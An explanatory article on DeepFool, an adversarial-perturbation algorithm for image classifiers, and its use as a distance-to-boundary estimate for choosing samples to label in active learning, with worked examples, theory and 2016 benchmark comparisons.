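# DeepFool perturbations as a measure of distance to the decision boundary, and their use in selecting samples to label

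## What is a decision boundary, and why label samples near it?

DeepFool is an algorithm that finds a very small change to an input that changes the class a classifier predicts. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published it in 2016. The length of the change estimates how far the input lies from the classifier's *decision boundary*, the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie. In *active learning*, people use the current model to help choose which samples to label next, and researchers have used DeepFool's distance estimate to make that choice. Attackers can also use the estimate to copy models that they can only query, or to learn about their training data.

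### Classifiers, boundaries and distance

A classifier takes an input $x$, represented as a list of numbers, and returns one raw score, called a *logit*, for each class. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits might take a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which is a list of 784 numbers, and return ten logits. If $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$, the predicted class is the $k$ with the largest $f_k(x)$. Most systems then convert the logits into probabilities that add up to one, but this keeps their order, so it doesn't change the predicted class.

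Each input is a point in a space with one axis for each number in the input (784 axes for the digit image). The classifier divides that space into one region per class, and a region may have many separate pieces. The decision boundary is where regions meet. For a linear classifier, the boundary is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a *hyperplane* in more). A deep network, which passes the input through many layers, can have a boundary that bends almost anywhere.

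Measuring distance in this space requires a *norm*, a rule for the length of a change. The Euclidean or ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. Brightening every pixel of the digit image by 0.01 makes a change with ℓ∞ norm 0.01 and ℓ2 norm 0.28. Brightening only one pixel, by 0.28, gives the same ℓ2 norm but an ℓ∞ norm 28 times larger. Distances here are ℓ2 unless another norm is named.

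The other tool is the *gradient with respect to the input*: a list of slopes, one per input number, giving how fast some score rises as that number increases. (Training a network uses gradients with respect to its weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the input moves.) Take a linear classifier with two classes, and let $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$ be the gap between their logits, so that the boundary is where $g(x) = 0$. The gradient of $g$ is $w$ everywhere. Moving one unit of distance straight along $w$ changes $g$ by $\lVert w \rVert_2$, and no other direction changes it faster, so the distance from $x$ to the boundary is

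$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert_2}.$$

With $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the gap is 20 and the length of $w$ is 5, so the boundary is 4 units from $x$.

For deep networks this distance turned out to be surprisingly small. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could arbitrarily change a network's prediction on a test image by adding a tiny, computed vector, or *perturbation*, that no human eye could detect. They had expected such small perturbations to leave the prediction unchanged, since they cannot change what object an image shows. They named the perturbed images *adversarial examples* and found that examples computed against one network often fooled another trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have adversarial examples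 too, although people often took them for a defect of deep networks in particular. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses much the same definition, in which an adversarial example is a natural-looking input $\tilde{x}$, very close to a real example $x$, on which the network gives a wrong output. If the network classifies $x$ correctly, a decision boundary runs between the two.

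### The active learning loop

Labels cost money, and unlabelled data is often nearly free. Active learning tries to exploit the difference. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, describe it as an interaction between a learner and an *oracle*, which returns the label of any sample that the learner submits. The oracle is usually a human annotator. In the most studied version the learner has a fixed *pool* of unlabelled samples, and the loop runs like this:

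1. Train a model on the few samples that already have labels.
2. Use the model to give every sample in the pool a score for how useful its label would be.
3. Send the top-scoring samples to the oracle.
4. Add the answers to the training set, retrain, and go back to step 2 until the money runs out.

In another version of active learning, the learner generates its own inputs to be labeled. This suits an automated oracle better than a person, who may not be able to label a synthetic image sensibly.

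How well the method works depends on the score in step 2. The measure of performance is *label complexity*, which *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) defines as the number of calls to the labelling oracle. *Passive learning*, the ordinary alternative, labels samples drawn at random.

### Ten labels instead of a thousand

The standard illustration is a line of 1,000 unlabelled points, where every point left of some unknown threshold belongs to class 0 and every other point to class 1. The threshold can fall in 1,001 places, counting the two cases in which all the points share a class. Labelling the middle point rules out about half of these places. If its label is 0, for example, the threshold lies to its right, and every point to its left must also be class 0. Labelling the middle point of those that remain halves the number of places again, and since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, ten labels are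 always enough to locate the threshold.

Random labelling needs far more labels. To locate the switch exactly, the learner needs the labels of the two points on either side of it, and a random draw of $n$ points contains both with probability of about $(n/1000)^2$. A 50% chance of drawing both takes roughly 707 labels, and a 95% chance takes about 975. Random labelling is also worse when an approximate location is enough. After 100 random labels, the switch typically lies somewhere in a stretch of about 18 unlabelled points, while halving narrows it that far with six labels.

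In 2005 Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, used this example to state the general pattern. To get the error rate below ε, a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, and halving needs on the order of log(1/ε). This is what the literature means by an exponential saving. (Only the labels get cheaper. The pool still has to hold about 1/ε points.)

Each time, halving picks the point closest to the current best guess at the boundary. Labeling a point far from that guess on either side would only confirm what the earlier labels already imply, so the rule of thumb is to label samples near the boundary.

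### What theory promises, and when

In more than one dimension, the rule of labelling near the boundary is best understood for a linear separator, a hyperplane that splits the data into two classes. *Margin Based Active Learning* (Balcan, Broder and Zhang, 2007) analyses this case, assuming that the hyperplane passes through the origin, that the data are spread evenly over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and that some hyperplane fits every label without error. The methods it studies keep a current hyperplane, request labels only in a band around it, refit the hyperplane, and narrow the band.

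Suppose the current hyperplane is tilted by an angle θ from the true one. Every point on which the two disagree then lies within distance sin θ of the current hyperplane, so only labels from this band can reveal the error. With evenly spread data, the error rate is θ/π, and the disputed points make up a roughly constant share of the band however narrow it gets. A batch of labels whose size depends on the dimension $d$, but not on the target error ε, is therefore enough to halve θ, and about log(1/ε) such rounds bring the error down to ε. Dasgupta, summarising earlier results for this setting, puts the total on the order of $d \log(d/\varepsilon)$ labels, against $d/\varepsilon$ for passive learning. For 100 dimensions and an error of one in a thousand, that is about 1,150 labels against 100,000, ignoring constants.

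Real data do not lie evenly on a sphere, but that assumption can be relaxed somewhat. In *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, Balcan and Long (2012) proved an exponential reduction in the number of labels needed for distributions that are nearly log-concave, a family that includes the Gaussian in any number of dimensions. The method still needs a pool that contains samples close to the boundary, since those are the ones it selects for labeling.

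The requirement that the hyperplane pass through the origin matters, as Dasgupta showed with data on a circle and any straight line allowed as the separator. Suppose the true line cuts off a sliver holding 1% of the points. Until a query lands in the sliver, every label is the same, so the learner can't start narrowing down the boundary. The circle has room for 100 such slivers that don't overlap, and each query rules out only one, so the learner must check about half of them to have an even chance of finding the right one. Active learning saves nothing here, even with perfect labels. Once the learner has an example of each class, it can find the boundary by halving, which takes few queries. The number of queries needed to reach that point depends on how rare the rarer class is. Twenty years later, the method in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025), which handles noisy labels on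 Gaussian data, needs on the order of $\min\{1/p, 1/\varepsilon\}$ queries plus a term in $d$, where $p$ is the share of the rarer class. That count is close to the best possible, although the learner in that setting may query any input.

A support vector machine is a classifier that separates the labelled samples with the hyperplane that has the widest empty margin on either side. *Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification* (Tong and Koller, 2001) gave a reason to query the pool samples nearest that hyperplane. All the hyperplanes that agree with the labels so far form the *version space*. Each new label cuts this space in two and rules out one part, so the best query cuts it near the middle. The support vector machine's hyperplane sits near the centre of the version space, at least when that space isn't too lopsided, and the labels of the samples closest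 to the hyperplane cut closest to the centre. In the paper's text classification experiments, this kind of selection significantly reduced the number of labels needed. This evidence is separate from the proofs, because nobody had shown that collections of documents meet the proofs' conditions, and it is more relevant to anyone with real data.

### What noise does

In the earlier example of 1,000 points with the switch after point 700, halving queries point 500 first. If the oracle mistakenly returns 1 instead of 0, the search moves left, finds only zeros, and places the switch just before point 500. That one wrong label causes about 200 wrong predictions. The same mistake would barely affect a passive learner with several hundred random labels.

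Querying samples near the boundary between two classes makes label noise more likely, because annotators often disagree on these samples. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, call most active learning strategies "noise seeking" because the most informative samples are typically also the most noise-prone.

The same problem arises when every label is correct but the model has the wrong shape for the data. Let points 1 to 400 be class 0, 401 to 460 class 1, 461 to 500 class 0, and the rest class 1. No single threshold separates the classes. The best one, after point 400, misclassifies 40 points. Halving labels point 500, gets class 0, and then searches only to the right. It ends with a threshold after point 500, which misclassifies 60 points. Labeling more points near that threshold would not move it.

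Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford repaired the search with an algorithm, A², that never discards a candidate classifier over one disagreement with a label. It draws and labels batches of samples from the region where the remaining candidates disagree, computes upper and lower bounds on each candidate's error, and drops a candidate only when its lower bound exceeds the smallest upper bound among the rest. For thresholds, and for separators through the origin on evenly spread data, this keeps the exponential saving in labels as long as the noise is small compared with the target error.

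With more noise, no algorithm can keep this saving. Let η be the error rate of the best classifier available, and suppose the learner wants to come within ε of it. Any active learner then needs at least on the order of $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels. With η at 10% and ε at 0.1%, that is about 10,000 labels, and halving ε quadruples the number, as it does for passive learning. An active learner may still need fewer labels than a passive one by some factor, but the number no longer grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks. Balcan, Broder and Zhang analysed a milder kind of noise, related to Tsybakov's noise condition, which limits how much of the data may have nearly random labels.

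### The distance nobody can compute

All of this assumes that the learner can tell which samples are near the boundary. For a linear classifier, computing the distance takes one division. For a deep network, the *input distance*, the true distance from $x$ to the nearest decision boundary, is the length of the shortest perturbation $r$ for which $x + r$ gets a different predicted class from $x$. No closed formula gives this length, so it has to be found by search. Ducoffe and Precioso (2018) explain in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* that the geometric shape of the network's boundary is not known in advance and that computing the exact distance to it is intractable.

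Some quantities that take little compute can stand in for the distance to the boundary. One is the *logit margin*, the gap between the highest and second-highest logit, which takes a single pass through the network. It isn't a distance, because multiplying every logit by ten makes the margin ten times larger without moving the boundary. A sample can also have a large margin and still lie close to the boundary if the logits change steeply around it. Adversarial examples are a case of this, since a tiny perturbation overturns a confident prediction. Another stand-in is the distance to the closest sample in the pool with a different predicted class. It is never smaller than the distance to the boundary, because the straight line between the two samples must cross a boundary. It is often far larger, because two photographs of different things lie far apart even when a boundary passes right next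 to one of them.

Any perturbation that changes a sample's predicted class gives an upper bound on the sample's distance to the decision boundary, and shorter perturbations give tighter bounds. Ducoffe and Precioso therefore used DeepFool, an adversarial attack that searches for short perturbations by repeatedly treating the network as linear around the current point. Their method, DeepFool Active Learning (DFAL), requests labels for the samples whose predicted class DeepFool can change with the smallest perturbations.

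## How does DeepFool find a small change that flips a label?

DeepFool extends the exact solution for a linear classifier to deep networks by applying it several times in a row, each time replacing the network with the linear classifier that matches it at the current point. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, stated the task as a minimisation:

$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x + r) \neq \hat{k}(x),$$

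where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the class the network predicts for $x$. The true label doesn't appear in this problem.

### Projecting onto a hyperplane

The two-class linear classifier from earlier has the logit gap, or score, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and the sign of $f$ decides the class. Adding a perturbation $r$ to the input changes the score by $w \cdot r$, so the perturbed input lies on the boundary exactly when $w \cdot r = -f(x)$.

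Many perturbations meet this condition. In the earlier example, with $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the score is 20. Lowering the first input number by 6.67 brings it to zero, and so does lowering the second by 5. Neither is the shortest way. The shortest perturbation runs straight along $w$, and its length is the distance $|f(x)| / \lVert w \rVert_2$:

$$r_* = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w.$$

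In the example, $r_* = -\tfrac{20}{25}(3, 4) = (-2.4, -3.2)$, which has length 4. The new point is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and its score is $1.8 + 3.2 - 5 = 0$. The vector $r_*$ is the perpendicular from $x$ to the hyperplane.

### Following a curved boundary

The score of a deep network isn't linear, but it has a gradient at almost every point. DeepFool treats the score near the current point $x_i$ as a linear function with value $f(x_i)$ and slope $\nabla f(x_i)$, and takes the projection step for that function:

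$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\lVert \nabla f(x_i) \rVert_2^2}\, \nabla f(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i.$$

The new point usually misses the boundary because the linear function is only an approximation. DeepFool then computes the gradient at that point and steps again. It stops when the sign of $f$ changes, and its output is the sum of all the steps.

For example, let $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$, which is zero on the circle of radius 1 and positive outside it. Suppose DeepFool starts at $(2, 0)$, one unit away from the circle.

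| Current point | Score $f$ | Gradient length | Length of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| (1.25, 0) | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 0.225 |
| (1.025, 0) | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.0247 |
| (1.0003, 0) | 0.0006 | 2.0006 | 0.0003 |

Three steps cover all but 0.0003 of the distance, but the points never cross the circle. If one is at $x_1 = 1 + e$, the next is at $1 + e^2/(2 + 2e)$, which is still more than 1. In exact arithmetic the sign would never change, so the loop would run forever.

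Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that the procedure often converges to a point on the boundary. To reach the other side, they multiply the final perturbation by $1 + \eta$, with $\eta = 0.02$ in their experiments. After three steps on the circle, the total perturbation has length 0.9997. Scaling increases this to 1.0197, which lands at $x_1 = 0.980$, just inside the circle, but makes the distance estimate 2% too long.

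The first step can go too far when the starting point is on the other side of a curved boundary. At $(0.5, 0)$, inside the circle, the score is −0.75 and the gradient has length 1, so the first step ends at $(1.25, 0)$. DeepFool stops there because the sign has changed, and it has no step that moves the point back toward the boundary. The resulting perturbation has length 0.75, where 0.5 would have been enough.

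### Newton's method with one equation and many unknowns

Newton's method finds a root of a function of one variable by following the tangent line to zero, which gives the update $x - f(x)/f'(x)$. In the circle example, every point DeepFool visits lies on the horizontal axis, so its steps are Newton's steps for $x_1^2 - 1 = 0$.

An image classifier gives one equation, $f(x) = 0$, with one unknown for every input number. Its linear approximation therefore has infinitely many roots, which form a hyperplane, and the method needs a rule for choosing one. *Inexact Newton Methods Applied to Under–Determined Systems* (Simonis, 2006) describes the standard rule, the *normal flow method*, which takes the root closest to the current point because a linear approximation is more likely to be good nearby than far away. For a single equation, DeepFool's projection lands on this same root, as Moosavi-Dezfooli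 and colleagues pointed out.

The same connection explains why so few steps are enough. Suppose that the gradient of $f$ changes by at most β per unit of distance. The linear approximation then misjudges the score after a step by at most $\tfrac{\beta}{2} \lVert r_i \rVert_2^2$. Since the approximation put the score at zero, this error is all that remains of it. If the gradient is also never shorter than some ζ, the next step has length at most

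$$\lVert r_{i+1} \rVert_2 \le \frac{\beta}{2\zeta} \lVert r_i \rVert_2^2.$$

Once the steps are short, each one is roughly the square of the one before. For the circle, β is 2, so the score after a first step of 0.75 is at most $0.75^2 = 0.5625$, and it equals that bound.

Walker and Watson (1990), in *Least-Change Secant Update Methods for Underdetermined Systems*, proved this kind of convergence for the normal flow method in general, provided the score at the starting point is small enough. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, gave a version for DeepFool with two classes. The steps converge to a point on the boundary if the input is within a certain distance of the boundary, which depends on β and ζ.

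These theorems guarantee that the steps approach a point on the boundary, but not that it is the nearest one. Walker and Watson point out that the solutions form a continuum, so one cannot tell in advance which solution the steps will approach. The theorems also require a finite β, which does not exist for many common networks. These networks use rectified linear units, which make the score piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges. However, if a step ends in the same piece it started from, the linear approximation has no error and the step lands exactly on the boundary.

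### More than two classes

With $c$ classes, a linear classifier gives each class a region bounded by flat faces, a polyhedron. Each face is the set of points where that class ties with one other class. To find the nearest way out, DeepFool computes the distance to the tie with every other class $k$ and picks the smallest:

$$\hat{l} = \arg\min_{k \neq \hat{k}(x)} \frac{|f_k(x) - f_{\hat{k}(x)}(x)|}{\lVert w_k - w_{\hat{k}(x)} \rVert_2}.$$

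For a linear classifier, DeepFool computes the distance to the boundary with each other class by dividing the logit gap by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, which is the fastest rate at which the gap can close. The perturbation moves the input to its projection onto the nearest of these boundaries.

The nearest decision boundary is not always the one with the class that has the second-highest logit. Suppose a network gives an image the logits 8 for cat, 7 for dog and 5 for fox. The gaps to cat are 1 for dog and 3 for fox. If the difference between the class's gradient and cat's has length 2 for dog and 10 for fox, the distances to the boundaries are $1/2 = 0.5$ and $3/10 = 0.3$, so the fox boundary is nearer. Moving the image 0.3 units toward it closes the gap of 3, while dog gains at most 0.6 on cat and stays at least 0.4 behind. The logit margin is 1,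 which is the gap to dog, even though dog's boundary is farther away.

Dividing the logit margin by the gradient length also makes the result independent of the logits' scale, since multiplying every logit by ten makes both the margin and the gradient differences ten times larger.

For a deep network, DeepFool replaces the weight vectors with gradients at the current point and repeats. The full algorithm is:

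1. Record the class $\hat{k}(x_0)$ that the network predicts for the original input.
2. At the current point $x_i$, compute every logit and its gradient with respect to the input.
3. For every class $k$ other than $\hat{k}(x_0)$, compute the gap $f'_k = f_k(x_i) - f_{\hat{k}(x_0)}(x_i)$ and the gradient difference $w'_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_{\hat{k}(x_0)}(x_i)$.
4. Choose the class $\hat{l}$ with the smallest $|f'_k| / \lVert w'_k \rVert_2$.
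5. Add the step $r_i = \dfrac{|f'_{\hat{l}}|}{\lVert w'_{\hat{l}} \rVert_2^2}\, w'_{\hat{l}}$, which raises the logit of $\hat{l}$ relative to that of the original class.
6. If the predicted class is still $\hat{k}(x_0)$, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop, add up the steps, and multiply the sum by $1 + \eta$.

DeepFool compares the original class with the other classes at every iteration, but the nearest other class can change from one iteration to the next. For example, the first step might move toward dog, and the network might end up predicting fox. The loop ends when the network predicts any class other than the original.

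The procedure is greedy. Each step is the best one for the current linear approximation, and no later step revises it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stated that it comes with no guarantee of finding the minimal perturbation, and defended it on the ground that the perturbations turn out very small in practice. (Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later found shorter ones by adding a correction step, at about twice the cost.)

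### Choices that change the answer

People who reimplement DeepFool make several small decisions that affect the distance it returns, sometimes by a lot.

The most consequential choice is whether to use logits or probabilities. The decision boundary is the same for both, but the linear approximations are very different. In the first example, the logit gap is 20 and DeepFool finds the distance of 4 in one step. The gap between the two probabilities is $\tanh(20/2)$, which is almost exactly 1, and its gradient has a length of only about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, because small changes to the input barely affect a confident prediction. With probabilities, the first step would therefore be about 48 million units long. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) and *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues,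 2020) both give the algorithm in terms of probabilities. *deepfool.py*, a third-party PyTorch implementation, specifies in capital letters that the network must output the values before they are converted to probabilities.

Implementations also differ in how they treat inputs that the network already misclassifies. The version in Wiyatno and colleagues' review stops when the prediction differs from the true label, so it leaves these inputs unchanged. They note that the original algorithm would push such an input to the nearest boundary and might even correct the mistake. thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.deepfool*, from an attack library, also returns misclassified inputs unchanged. This suits an attacker who wants errors but not active learning, where the pool has no labels and the goal is to measure each sample's distance to the boundary, whichever side it is on.

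*deepfool.py* also differs from the published algorithm by applying the 2% scaling after every step instead of only at the end. It scales the running total, tests the scaled point and takes the next gradient there. On the circle, this version crosses the boundary on the third step with a perturbation of length 1.0003, compared with 1.0197 with scaling only at the end. The code also adds 0.0001 to the length of each step.

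The projection formula does not limit pixel values, so a perturbed image can contain pixels darker than black or brighter than white. CleverHans, another attack library, has parameters for the minimum and maximum pixel values.

Finally, the search can fail. At the centre of the circle, the gradient is zero and the formula divides by zero. *deepfool.py* stops after at most 50 iterations and returns whatever perturbation it has reached, along with the number of iterations, so users have to check that the class changed. Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track how far images lie from the boundary during training, and counted only successful perturbations. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise to it and tried again until it succeeded.

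### What a distance costs

Computing the logit margin takes one forward pass, but each iteration of DeepFool takes one backward pass per class to compute the gradients. That is 10 backward passes for a network with 10 classes and 1,000 for one that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Implementations avoid most of this by testing only a few classes. *deepfool.py* takes the ten classes with the highest logits on the original image, so each iteration needs ten backward passes, one for the predicted class and nine for its rivals. CleverHans also keeps only the top candidates. This shortcut can miss the nearest boundary, since a class with a low logit may have a steep gradient. If the code considered only cat and its runner-up in the example above, it would return 0.5 instead of 0.3.

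With ten classes and three iterations, DeepFool takes 30 backward passes per image, or 1.5 million for a pool of 50,000 images. Computing the logit margin for the same pool takes 50,000 forward passes. DeepFool often needs fewer backward passes in practice. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues counted an average of 14 gradient computations per image on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 23 on an ImageNet network. At ten gradients per iteration, these averages would correspond to between one and three iterations per image.

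Stopping after one iteration takes even less computation and gives the estimate $|f'_{\hat{l}}| / \lVert w'_{\hat{l}} \rVert_2$, but doesn't check that the class changes. In the circle example, this estimate is 0.75, while the true distance is 1. Mickisch and colleagues describe a study by Jiang and colleagues that used a one-step version aimed at a chosen class. The study used the results to build a measure that correlates with how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data.

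### Other norms

The projection formula has a counterpart for other ways of measuring length. For the ℓp norm, which raises the size of each change to the power $p$, adds them up and takes the $p$-th root, a bound on the size of $w \cdot r$ called Hölder's inequality gives the shortest possible perturbation a length of $|f(x)| / \lVert w \rVert_q$, where $q = p/(p-1)$. DeepFool then picks the class with the smallest $|f'_k| / \lVert w'_k \rVert_q$ and takes the step

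$$r_i = \frac{|f'_{\hat{l}}|}{\lVert w'_{\hat{l}} \rVert_q^q}\, |w'_{\hat{l}}|^{q-1} \odot \operatorname{sign}(w'_{\hat{l}}),$$

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. Setting $p = 2$ gives back the projection. For the ℓ∞ norm, $q$ is 1 and the step becomes

$$r_i = \frac{|f'_{\hat{l}}|}{\lVert w'_{\hat{l}} \rVert_1}\, \operatorname{sign}(w'_{\hat{l}}),$$

which changes every input number by the same amount, up or down.

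For the classifier with $w = (3, 4)$ and a score of 20, the ℓ∞ step lowers both numbers by $20/7 \approx 2.86$. Its largest change is smaller than that of the ℓ2 projection, which lowers the second number by 3.2, but its ℓ2 length is 4.04 instead of 4. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the step that minimizes it changes only the number with the steepest slope, here lowering the second number by 5. DeepFool uses the norm to choose the class as well as the step, so which boundary is nearest can depend on the norm.

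### The fast gradient sign method and Szegedy's method

When DeepFool appeared, there were two main ways to compute adversarial perturbations. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast one, the *fast gradient sign method*. It starts from the training cost $J(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly a network with weights θ does on input $x$ with label $y$, and treats that cost as linear around $x$. Among all perturbations that change no input number by more than ε, the one that raises the linear cost the most moves every number by exactly ε, in the direction in which the cost increases:

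$$r = \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

This takes one gradient, and the method relies on the input having many dimensions. If a linear score has $n$ weights of average size $m$, changing each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The largest change to any input stays at $\varepsilon$ however many inputs there are, while the effect on the score grows with $n$. An attacker can therefore change the score of an image with many pixels by a large amount while changing each pixel only slightly.

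The experiments in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* support this. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, here with pixel values between 0 and 1, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s. A more flexible neural network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On an ImageNet photograph, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the classification by GoogLeNet, a deep image network.

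For a linear classifier with two classes, the fast gradient sign method and ℓ∞ DeepFool perturb a sample in the same direction. The fast gradient sign method uses a chosen size ε, which may or may not change the class, while DeepFool computes the size needed to change it. With one ε for a whole dataset, the fast gradient sign method perturbs every sample by the same amount, so the perturbation size can't be used to rank samples by distance to the decision boundary.

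*Intriguing properties of neural networks* had already treated the size as the unknown. Its method picks a target class $l$ and looks for the shortest $r$ that makes the network predict $l$ while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Solving this exactly is hard, so the method minimises

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x + r,\, l)$$

instead, where the loss is small when the network predicts $l$ and the constant $c$ sets the weight on shortness. A general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS does the minimising, and a search over $c$ repeats the whole job for different values. If the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), the answer would be exact. For neural networks it is an approximation, and a slow one, because every value of $c$ is an optimisation of its own.

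### The 2016 measurements

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the three methods on six networks. For each image they divided the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation by the ℓ2 norm of the image, which makes small digits and large photographs comparable. They then averaged these ratios over the test set (the validation set for ImageNet). The table gives the averages, with the time per image in brackets.

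| Network and data | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
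| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not run |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not run |

The times for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were measured on a 2015 laptop without GPU acceleration, and those for ImageNet on a GTX 750 Ti, a modest graphics card for its time. All six networks are old, so the absolute times now matter less than the ratios.

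Szegedy's method found perturbations only 4% to 30% longer than DeepFool's, but took at least 30 times as long to compute them. Both lengths are upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary, so DeepFool's is the better estimate in every row. Both methods could still overestimate the distance, even though their results are similar. DeepFool stopped after fewer than three iterations in these experiments, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report fewer than four for more recent image classifiers.

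The comparison with the fast gradient sign method makes DeepFool's advantage look larger than it should. DeepFool's perturbations were 3.5 to 25 times shorter, though it took four to ten times as long. But the fast gradient sign method is designed for the ℓ∞ norm, and the table measures ℓ2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also set its ε to the smallest value that made the network misclassify 90% of the images, and most of those images would have needed less. A fairer way to use the method as a measure of distance would be to search for the smallest successful ε for each image.

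A second set of results avoids the first of these problems by running the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool and measuring in ℓ∞. On LeNet with MNIST, the average relative perturbation was 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for the fast gradient sign method. On Network in Network with CIFAR-10, it was 0.008 for DeepFool and 0.024 for the fast gradient sign method. Across the four networks tested this way, DeepFool's perturbations were about two to three times smaller, a much narrower lead than in the first set of results. On some datasets, the fast gradient sign method also could not make the network misclassify every image, however large ε was, because it moves each image in a single direction that does not always lead out of the class.

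Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image is enough to fool a state-of-the-art network. Their ImageNet averages are larger, at about 1/370 of the image's size for CaffeNet and 1/530 for GoogLeNet. Even so, for an image whose pixels are around 128 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the GoogLeNet average is a typical change of only a quarter of one brightness level per pixel. Saving the perturbed image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round much of that change away.

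Relative perturbations are about a hundred times smaller for GoogLeNet on ImageNet than for LeNet on MNIST. The dimension argument predicts a drop, because an ImageNet photograph has far more input values than an MNIST digit. But the experiment can't isolate that cause, because the networks and the kinds of image also differ. The ImageNet network also has 999 rival classes whose boundaries might lie close to any given image, compared with nine for the digit classifier.

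## How accurately does DeepFool measure the distance to the boundary?

If DeepFool changes an image's predicted class with a perturbation of length 0.3, the image lies at most 0.3 from the decision boundary. The predicted class differs at the two ends of the straight line from the original image to the perturbed one. Because logits change continuously, two classes must tie for the highest logit somewhere on that line. The point where they tie is on the boundary, and it is no farther from the original image than the perturbed image is.

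Any perturbation that changes an image's class is at least as long as the distance to the boundary, whether it comes from DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method or a random guess. When several methods change the class of the same image, any perturbation longer than the shortest one overestimates the distance by at least the difference in their lengths.

The perturbation does have to change the class, though. In the circle example, the true distance was 1, but DeepFool's first step covered only 0.75 and did not change the class. Stopping there would have underestimated the distance.

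### What the shortest perturbation looks like

The minimal perturbation ends exactly on the boundary. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, prove this by contradiction: if it ended beyond the boundary, stopping at the crossing would make it shorter. (Strictly speaking, two classes tie there, so changing the class takes a further push of any size, however tiny. DeepFool's 2% scaling supplies one.)

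The minimal perturbation $r_*$ meets the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise moving its end point slightly along the boundary could shorten it. For two classes with logit gap $f$, the gradient of $f$ is perpendicular to the boundary, so $r_*$ is parallel to $\nabla f(x + r_*)$.

Passing both tests is necessary for a perturbation to be the shortest, but not sufficient. For example, from $(0.5, 0)$ inside the unit circle, moving 1.5 to the left reaches the circle at a right angle, but moving 0.5 to the right also reaches it.

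Each DeepFool step follows the gradient at the point where the step begins. The total perturbation is the sum of these steps, which point in slightly different directions, and nothing in the algorithm forces it to be perpendicular to the decision boundary.

### An ellipse

This problem doesn't arise in the circle example because every gradient there points straight away from the centre. Let $f(x) = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 - 4$, which is zero on an ellipse four units wide and two units high, and suppose DeepFool starts at $(2, 1)$, outside the ellipse.

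| Current point | Score $f$ | Gradient | Length of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 | (4, 8) | 0.447 |
| (1.8, 0.6) | 0.68 | (3.6, 4.8) | 0.113 |
| (1.732, 0.509) | 0.038 | (3.46, 4.07) | 0.007 |
| (1.727, 0.504) | 0.0001 | (3.45, 4.03) | 0.00003 |

The total perturbation is $(-0.273, -0.496)$, which has length 0.566. The nearest point of the ellipse is $(1.665, 0.554)$, at a distance of 0.558. DeepFool's perturbation is therefore 1.5% too long, or 3.5% with the 2% scaling. It ends on the ellipse, but its direction is about 12 degrees from the perpendicular to the ellipse there.

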